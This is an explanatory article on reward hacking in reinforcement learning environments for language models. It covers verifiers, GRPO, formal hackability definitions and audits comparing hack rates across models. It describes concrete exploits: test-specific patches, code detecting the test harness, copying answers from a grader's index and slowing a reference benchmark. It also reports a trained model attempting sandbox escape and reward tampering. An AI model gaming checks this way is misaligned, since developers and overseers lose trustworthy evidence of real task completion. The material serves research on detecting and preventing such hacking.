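# Hackability of Reinforcement Learning Environments: Why It Depends on the Model, the Prompting and the Budget

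## Training environments, verifiers and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach mathematics, programming and long stretches of work with software tools. An *environment* here includes the task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the *verifier*, the program or model that turns an attempt into a reward. An environment is *hackable* when a model can earn the reward without doing the task. Audits often report hackability as a percentage of tasks. That percentage changes with the model used to probe the environment, how strongly its instructions push it to look for flaws, and how many attempts or training steps it gets.

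### One coding task, from prompt to update

SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, has all the parts of an environment. The prompt is an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, and the model also gets the project's code. The model being trained is the *policy*. It can produce many different responses to the same prompt, some more likely than others, and each response it produces is an *attempt*. Here the attempt is a patch, a set of edits to the code. The verifier applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more probable and unrewarded ones less so. This loop repeats many times, each time with a slightly different policy. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded more than 19.3 million attempts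 over 325 training runs, about 59,000 per run, on problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises.

The reward depends only on the tests, which cover only part of what an issue asks for. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. One task concerns settings for encrypted connections in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's patch passed the tests, but it applied the settings only to the exact file names that appear in them, so the feature would not have worked for files with other names. A patch for another task checked whether one of the project's test functions was calling it, and changed its behaviour if so.

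A *loophole* is a kind of wrong output or action that the verifier accepts. In the Django case, it is any patch that handles only the file names in the tests. An *exploit* is a single attempt that earns reward through a loophole, such as one of those patches. One loophole can allow any number of exploits. Loopholes in coding environments fall into two broad kinds. The agent can write the expected answers into its solution, or it can interfere with the tests themselves. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes both in its overview of current agents.

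### Telling an exploit from a solution

A patch can pass the tests and still be an exploit, so an audit needs a stricter check. A *gold check* tests whether the attempt really did the task. It is hidden from the policy and does not affect the reward. If it did, it would become part of the verifier, and training would start to optimize the policy against it too.

In a mathematics example from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the verifier was a language model that judged the policy's answer against a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept a lone punctuation mark or just the opening words of an explanation. The gold check, which gave no reward, was a much simpler program that compared the final answer with the reference by rule. It agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and in the other five the policy had the right answer in the wrong format.

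For code, Rajan ran each passing patch and the project's own correct fix on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if the results differed. Without this step, an audit would count some correct fixes as exploits. When a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could not see the correct fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" over three runs turned out to be the correct fix. If a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct fix.

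A gold check can also be too strict. Rajan applied the same comparison to the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model whose developers had kept only training examples that passed the tests. Of 873 examples, 169 behaved differently from the correct fix on an input that the issue describes. A language model then reviewed those 169 under a fixed rubric and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless (for example, different ordering or formatting) and 18 unclear. No person labelled any of the cases. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 19.4% if every difference counts as wrong, and 6.9% if only the 60 do. One of the 60 patches recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

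### The boat race, and what counts as hacking

The problem is older than language models. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The verifier was the game's score, and the loophole was the circling. A gold check that the boat had finished the course would have been easy to write.

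The agent broke no rule of the game, which is why definitions of *reward hacking* tend to refer to the task that someone meant to set. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the term for a model that "finds ways to fool its training process" and earns rewards without completing the assigned task. In 2025 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, took a similar view of cheating in evaluations. It judges the validity of a measurement by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and treats the model's understanding of that intent as a separate question. On this reading, a policy can hack a reward by accident, and an environment can be hackable even if no model has hacked it yet.

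### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

How far one exploit changes a model depends on the algorithm that converts rewards into updates. A common choice for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older method. Its central idea is to compare attempts at the same prompt with one another:

1. The current policy makes a group of attempts at one prompt, often eight or sixteen.
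2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. This gives the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

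If one attempt in eight earns a reward, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. In general, if *k* of *G* attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*). The table applies the formulas that Bay and Yearick (2026) set out for rewards of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

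| Rewarded attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded attempt | Advantage of each unrewarded attempt | Size of the whole group's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none rewarded | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none unrewarded | 0 |

If the policy cannot solve a prompt, seven of its eight attempts might be honest failures and the eighth an exploit that the verifier accepts. GRPO then receives seven zeros and a one, the same rewards as if the eighth attempt were a correct solution, and it reinforces the exploit with an advantage of 2.65. On an easy prompt, where six honest attempts also earn the reward, the same exploit would be one of seven successes and have an advantage of 0.38.

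The last column of the table complicates this a little. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update from a whole group equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a term for how the successes differ from the failures. Going by the standard deviation, a group with a lone success contributes less than an evenly split one, 0.33 against 0.50. But an exploit that is its group's only success receives the whole upward push of 0.33, whereas each of the four successes in an even split receives 0.125.

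A policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, and such groups are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two groups out of three. If one attempt in such a group instead uses an exploit that the verifier accepts, the policy learns only the exploit from that prompt.

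Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised that step for giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, and proposed an algorithm without it, Dr. GRPO. When the average is subtracted without dividing, a lone success in eight attempts scores 0.875 and one of four successes scores 0.5. A lone exploit therefore still scores higher than one of four, but the ratio falls from 2.65 under standard GRPO to 1.75.

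Lyu and colleagues measured this effect in real training runs with groups of eight. They sorted mathematics problems by how often a small starting policy solved them in eight tries, with one or two successes counted as hard and five to seven as easy. Because the policy almost never produced known exploits by itself, they first fine-tuned it to produce some at low, controlled rates. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Their formula divides by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, so a lone success in eight gets 2.47. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs exploitation took hold only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it take hold only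 on the easy ones. The hard and easy sets also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

### What exploits in training do to a model

Rewarding an exploit wastes a training step, and the model can carry the habit beyond the environment that taught it. In a study Anthropic summarised in August 2026, its researchers trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, tampered with its own reward function, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls the underlying disposition *reward-seeking*, meaning that the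 model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

The result is limited because another language model simulated every tool call in these tests, and because the model was trained on environments known to be bad, which is far from ordinary training. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model did no worse than a regular Opus when neither hacking nor grading was involved. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot until it was told in the prompt that it would be graded. Anthropic also suspected that flawed environments had contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic could not trace one model's biased reasoning to a single cause in training, and found that such reasoning did not become more frequent over the reinforcement learning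 runs it examined. The evidence that heavy exposure to exploits can make a model behave badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains any particular incident.

Developers therefore want to know how many of their environments are hackable before they train on them. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in production use, for faults that included broken tasks as well as reward hacking. Rajan cites an audit in which AI agents attacked 1,968 terminal tasks and found 323 of them (about 16%) hackable. Anthropic's figure depends on its own monitors and reviewers, and the audit's figure depends on the agents it used. Different agents, or the same ones with more tries, might have found more hackable tasks.

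## Defining hackability relative to a set of policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the earliest formal definition of hackability. It defines hackability relative to a stated set of policies, so the same reward function can be hackable for one set but not another. The definition compares two reward functions. The *proxy reward* is the one used in training, which in a language-model environment is the verifier's output. The *true reward* measures what the designer wanted, and a gold check is an attempt to estimate it.

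### Two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total it earns on average under the other. The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

When J₁ is the proxy, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. Ties do not count as reversals. If the policy set contains no such pair, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

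Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. One proxy gives reward only for the attic and the bedroom, and another gives reward only for the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
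|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because of a single pair of outcomes: it scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 0, but the owner values them at 1 and 2. The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes that the owner values differently, but it never puts two outcomes in the wrong order.

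A small change in what the owner wants can change whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

### Why the choice of policies decides the answer

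The proxy for attic and bedroom is unhackable only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. A robot that cleans the whole house on one day in six, and otherwise does nothing, earns an average of 0.33 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day, and no other room, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

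Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains all *stochastic* policies, meaning those that can choose their actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant (*trivial*) or both rank every policy identically (*equivalent*).

The argument is simplest for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose that two non-trivial rewards never reverse a pair of policies. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. By following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, an agent can earn any average reward between the two extremes. For any other policy, let α be the value of λ at which the mixture earns as much as that policy under J₁, and β the corresponding value under J₂. If α and β differ, a mixture halfway between them does better than the policy under one reward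 and worse under the other. This contradicts the assumption, so α and β must be equal for every policy, which makes the two rewards equivalent. For the robot that cleans only the kitchen, α is 0 under the proxy and β is 1/3 under the true reward. The halfway mixture cleans the whole house on one day in six.

Picking a policy at random once is different from picking actions at random at every step, so ordinary stochastic policies need another proof. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Given two such functions, unless one is a rescaled copy of the other, there is a direction in which one rises while the other falls. If a set contains some policy and every small variation on it, then it contains two variations along that direction that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The sets with this property include two that a developer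 might hope to fall back on, which are the set of all policies that score within some small margin of the best proxy reward and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. Given any reward function, there is another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, and the pair is unhackable. The proof gradually changes the given reward into its exact opposite. Two policies must swap places in the ranking during this change, and they are tied immediately before they swap. At the first such tie, the reward function has lost a distinction without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so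 the result doesn't hold for a set of two, where any two non-trivial rewards either agree on which policy is better or reverse them.

The finite result guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists. It does not guarantee that a designer has written one.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition for language models trained with GRPO, with J(π) as the average reward over prompts and π's responses to them. A model's possible parameter settings form a continuum of policies, but one with far fewer dimensions than the set of all conceivable policies, so the impossibility theorem does not strictly apply. Still, it is easy to construct a reversal for a verifier that gives 0 or 1. Suppose the verifier accepts one kind of wrong patch. A policy that fixes the bug in half of its attempts scores 0.5 on both the verifier and the gold check. A policy that submits the wrong patch in 60% of its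 attempts, and fails in the rest, scores 0.6 on the verifier and 0 on the gold check. Over all policies, a single false acceptance is therefore enough to make the environment hackable. Yet a verifier that accepts everything counts as unhackable, because a constant reward never ranks one policy above another. The definition is thus too coarse to help a developer choose between environments.

### Policies that training is unlikely to reach

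Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Because it treats the two rewards symmetrically, it counts complex behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if training would almost never find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They made no assumptions about which policies training passes through, since the results of deep reinforcement learning are hard to predict. For later work, they suggested measuring hackability in proportion to the probability that optimisation passes through a given sequence of policies, and ignoring reversals that lower the true reward by less than some ε.

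Skalse and colleagues also warn that, although unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues hand-built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five. Because no non-trivial unhackable pairs exist over the set of all policies, Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by restricting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation, for example by limiting it.

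*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the same reasoning to *world models*, which are learned simulators that an agent can plan or train in. A world model is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. As with rewards, exploitability is unavoidable over large sets of policies. Restricting the set to finitely many policies guarantees an interesting exception for rewards, but not for world models. The paper therefore also studies a relaxed version that counts a reversal only if the gap between the two policies exceeds ε both in the world model and in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any set of policies, no such reversal can occur if the agent plans fewer than √(ε/δ) effective steps ahead, where δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, the limit is 100 steps.

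### Comparison with a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a *base policy* π_base, such as a model of ordinary human driving, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The base policy separates reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal. For example, training a policy on the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but the negative was never a proxy for anything. The base policy also sets a threshold below which a result counts as hacking, since a proxy can lead to mediocre results without being hacked.

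A reward R̃ is a *correlated proxy* for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

r = E[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] > 0.

Here E is the average over those states and actions, J(π_base, R) is the base policy's average reward under R, and σ_R is the standard deviation of R. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy itself is *hackable* if this is true of a policy that is optimal for it:

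J(π, R) < J(π_base, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃).

In one environment, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers on a motorway. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. The policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

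Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in a language model trained on a learned reward. They also trained policies with a penalty for states and actions that the base policy seldom visits. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the penalty strength tuned for the best result. Values are comparable only within a row.

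| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model with learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Both training columns use the same proxy. They differ in how far the policy can move from its starting behaviour, and that decides whether hacking occurs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the gain in true reward. The bound falls as the new policy's behaviour moves away from the base policy's, and for a given distance it falls further when the correlation is weaker.

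They object that a proxy is unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which is too strict in practice. This is accurate for the set of all stochastic policies, but it overlooks finite sets of policies, where the proxy for attic and bedroom is unhackable without being a multiple of the true reward. Their point about a threshold is stronger, because the older definition counts a reversal between two excellent policies as much as one between a good policy and a disastrous one.

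The base-policy definition has gaps too. Whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on what its optimal policies do, even if no realistic training run would find them. The definition also compares overall averages, which can hide a good deal of exploitation. Suppose 16% of tasks have a loophole, every task is solvable, and the base policy solves half of all tasks. The worst policy with a perfect verifier score exploits the loopholes and honestly solves the other 84% of tasks. Its true reward is 0.84, well above the base policy's 0.5, so the verifier is not hackable under this definition, even though it rewards wrong answers on 16% of tasks.

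The correlation also places no constraint on states and actions that the base policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that an agent under intensive optimisation might exploit those states and actions. They train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, instead of relying on one fixed proxy.

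The two formal definitions nearly agree when the set of policies is very small. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a faulty proxy using preferences between the behaviour of the trained policy and that of a reference policy. They apply the definition of Skalse and colleagues to just those two policies. Under strong assumptions, including noise-free preferences, they prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the corrected reward is unhackable by both definitions. The guarantee covers only the policies compared. When they trained for longer on the corrected rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation.

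### Whether a loophole exists and whether a policy reaches it

Audits of language-model environments use a simpler working definition. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), whose audit of terminal tasks Rajan cites, calls a verifier hackable "if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction". This definition needs no reference policy or ranking. One confirmed exploit is enough to show that a verifier is hackable, and a verifier that accepts everything counts as hackable, as it should. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) likewise says its audit aims to find out whether a task can be hacked.

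The word "can" is the problem because it does not specify which agent, with what instructions, or after how many tries. It could mean either that a loophole exists, so the verifier would accept some wrong output or action, or that a particular policy produces one within the attempts it has.

One task studied by Zhong and colleagues shows how much the claims can differ. It comes from KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors. The verifier scores speed as the running time of a reference solution divided by the running time of the submission, so an agent can raise its score by speeding up its own code or by slowing down the reference. In 49 attempts, agents that could not see the verifier's code never slowed down the reference. Agents that could read the code did so twice. An audit made up only of the 49 blind attempts would have missed this loophole.

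Researchers can also guarantee that an environment has loopholes by planting them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes environments built this way, for example by leaving a file with the solution where the agent might look. A simple function checks whether each action uses a planted loophole. Because these loopholes are known to exist, the rate at which a model uses them measures only how readily it finds and takes them.

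### Measuring reach

Let H(π, e, n) be the probability that a policy π, under elicitation e, produces at least one exploit in n attempts at an environment. *Elicitation* means anything that pushes the model to look for exploits, such as an instruction to cheat, a hint, or sight of the verifier's code. If the attempts are independent and each one is an exploit with probability p, then

H = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

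The probability p is the *hack rate* of that policy, with that prompt, on that environment. For any one loophole, the hack rate is the policy's *propensity* multiplied by the verifier's *false-positive rate*. Propensity is the probability that the policy produces the loophole behaviour in one attempt, and the false-positive rate is the share of cases in which the verifier accepts that behaviour. A loophole exists if its false-positive rate is above zero. To reach it, a policy also needs a propensity above zero and enough attempts for the behaviour to appear.

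With a hack rate of 1%, 49 attempts find at least one exploit 39% of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95% of the time. With a hack rate of one in 10,000, H is about 0.5% for 49 attempts. If that rate stayed the same, a training run of 59,000 attempts, the average in the *SimHack* experiments, would include at least one exploit 99.7% of the time. The formula is only approximate if attempts influence each other, as they do when an attacker sees its own earlier failures, but the definition of H still applies.

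The percentage of hackable tasks reported by an audit is an estimate of the average of H over the audited tasks, for one choice of policy, elicitation and number of attempts. Rajan ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with the same prompt on the same 49 tasks, asking for up to three patches per task each time. The runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, and 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run. Every run therefore missed at least six tasks that another run exploited. For those tasks H was between 0 and 1, and a single run was not enough to identify them.

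Training needs an extension, because the policy changes as it goes. Write p_t for the hack rate that the policy has reached at step t if no exploit has yet appeared, and suppose it makes m attempts per step. Over T steps, the probability of at least one exploit is approximately

H = 1 − (1 − p₁)ᵐ × (1 − p₂)ᵐ × … × (1 − p_T)ᵐ.

Before the first exploit, the hack rate can change only as a side effect of rewards for other behaviour. Once the verifier has rewarded an exploit, GRPO reinforces it directly. The probability of at least one exploit therefore indicates when direct reinforcement can start, but determining whether exploitation then spreads requires measuring the hack rate during the run.

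The false-positive rate can also change during training, because the policy's outputs change. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, makes the general point that a calibration measured on one fixed policy stops holding once a policy trains against the verifier. It describes checking for this by rescoring the trained policy with verifiers that were not used in training. A policy that has learned only to satisfy its own verifier will score well with that verifier and badly with the others.

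### The objection that the hole is there anyway

When the verifier is an ordinary program, a loophole exists whether or not anyone finds it. If a test suite accepts a wrong patch, it accepts that patch from any model. One confirmed exploit therefore shows that the loophole exists, and it remains until someone changes the environment. For this reason, a security engineer might find it odd to call the same tests more hackable when a better attacker arrives.

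The objection is weaker for an audit that finds nothing. Zhong and colleagues stop attacking a task after three failed attempts in a round and describe it as robust against the *current* attacker, which is all the evidence supports. Showing that no loophole exists would require ruling out every wrong output the verifier might accept, and nobody can list them all for a realistic coding task. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together, and recommends that auditors name the attacker and repeat the runs.

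The existence of a loophole also does little to distinguish one environment from another, since tests cover only part of a task and some wrong program will usually pass. A language model that samples freely gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts H would approach 1 for nearly every environment with a loophole. Environments differ in how many attempts it takes to exploit one, and that depends on the model. The number of attempts also matters for training, because a loophole that the policy never tries earns no reward and so has no direct effect on the updates.

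The engineer's view is the better guide to repairs. A developer may reuse an environment for years with stronger models, and a later model may easily find a loophole that today's policy has almost no chance of reaching. Zhong and colleagues therefore let their attacker read the verifier's code, although the agents they want to defend against would not see it. They expect the resulting fixes to hold against those agents because the fixes remove the vulnerability itself, however an attacker finds it.

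## The same environment probed by different models

The same set of tasks can produce almost no reward hacking or a great deal of it, depending on the model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hack rate, at 0.8% over 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates, though Grok and Gemini Flash did worse still, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

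The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest. If each model hacked every scenario at its average rate, three attempts per scenario would produce an exploit in 95% of the scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real hack rates vary between scenarios, which lowers both figures, though neither can fall below the model's average rate. An auditor would therefore conclude that most of the scenarios are hackable when testing with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that almost none are when testing with GPT-6.2 Astra.

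The news reports omit the number of runs behind each rate, the software the models ran in and the method of judging, so the size of the gap is clearer than its causes.

### Thirteen models on the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a similar comparison in much more detail. The main part of the benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family is a workflow of six steps. The model works in a sandbox with a command line and a Python interpreter, has 15 minutes per task, and gets instructions that mention neither cheating nor monitoring.

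Every step can be solved honestly, but the working folders also contain files that make shortcuts possible, such as the grader's index files or a readable script that checks submissions. Thaman added no extra loopholes and tried to follow common practice. SWE-bench, for example, also leaves test files where the agent can read them.

Each run gets two scores. For the first, the gold check, a hidden grader recomputes the correct output. For the second, fixed rules search the log for signs of exploitation, such as reading leaked answers, tampering with the checking code, skipping required steps or hard-coding answers to visible checks.

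A run can produce the correct answer and still count as an exploit. In one run, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In two calls, o3 listed the task folder, found an index belonging to the grader, and copied the answers from it. The benchmark's exploit rate is broader than a strict hack rate because it includes shortcuts to correct answers and attempts to cheat that earned no reward.

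The table gives each model's success rate under the hidden grader and its exploit rates on the standard tasks and on harder variants of them.

| Model | Success (%) | Exploits, standard tasks (%) | Exploits, hard variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
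| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Runs cost between $5 and $50 each, so each model ran on only 40 task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. The 95% confidence interval for a model with no exploits extends to 1.3%, so it overlaps with the rates of the next four models. The gap between these models and the group from o1 downwards is much more reliable, because every interval in that group starts at 4.2% or higher.

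The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses and trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. V3's exploit rate is 0.6% and R1-Zero's is 13.9%, with a gap of between 11.7 and 15.1 percentage points in each of the four task families. R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks than V3, so greater skill explains little of the difference. However, Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining.

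Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At each company, the model with more emphasis on reinforcement-trained reasoning has the higher rate. These comparisons are weaker because the low-rate models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so deciding which model has "more" of it takes some judgement. Anthropic's low-rate model, Sonnet 4.5, is also newer than its high-rate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could differ from it in many other ways.

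*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares four pairs of open models in which the developer made the second model by training the first in reasoning with reinforcement learning. The second model exploited its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. The difference might reflect how much of the training consisted of coding.

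The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reinforcement-trained models. For DeepSeek, the increase from V3 to R1 was 56%, far below the 23-fold difference Thaman measured between V3 and R1-Zero. Both studies found an increase, but R1 and R1-Zero are different models and were tested on different tasks, so the results give little evidence of its size.

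### Ability, inclination and need

A model can have a low hack rate for three reasons. It may lack the *ability* to find and exploit a loophole. It may have the ability but little *inclination* to cheat. Or it may solve the task honestly and have no *need* to cheat.

A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose that a policy tries to cheat only when honest work fails. Let *s* be the probability that it can solve the task honestly, *u* the probability that it tries to cheat when it cannot, and *a* the probability that such an attempt succeeds. Its hack rate is then

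p = (1 − s) × u × a.

With invented numbers, three quite different policies can have the same hack rate, and a fourth can have one many times higher.

| Policy | s (solves honestly) | u (tries to cheat if stuck) | a (cheating works) | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| Able but disinclined | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| Strong enough not to need it | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.9% |
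| Able, inclined and often stuck | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 15% |

The first three policies would react differently to changes in the environment. If a hint raised the weak policy's *a* to 0.90, its hack rate would be about 40%. The strong policy would reach the same rate if harder tasks lowered its *s* to 0.10. The same fall in *s* would raise the disinclined policy's rate only to 1.6%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that some models not trained with reinforcement learning could not get far enough in a command-line environment for hacking to be possible. A reviewer who looked only at their hack rates might have thought they were honest.

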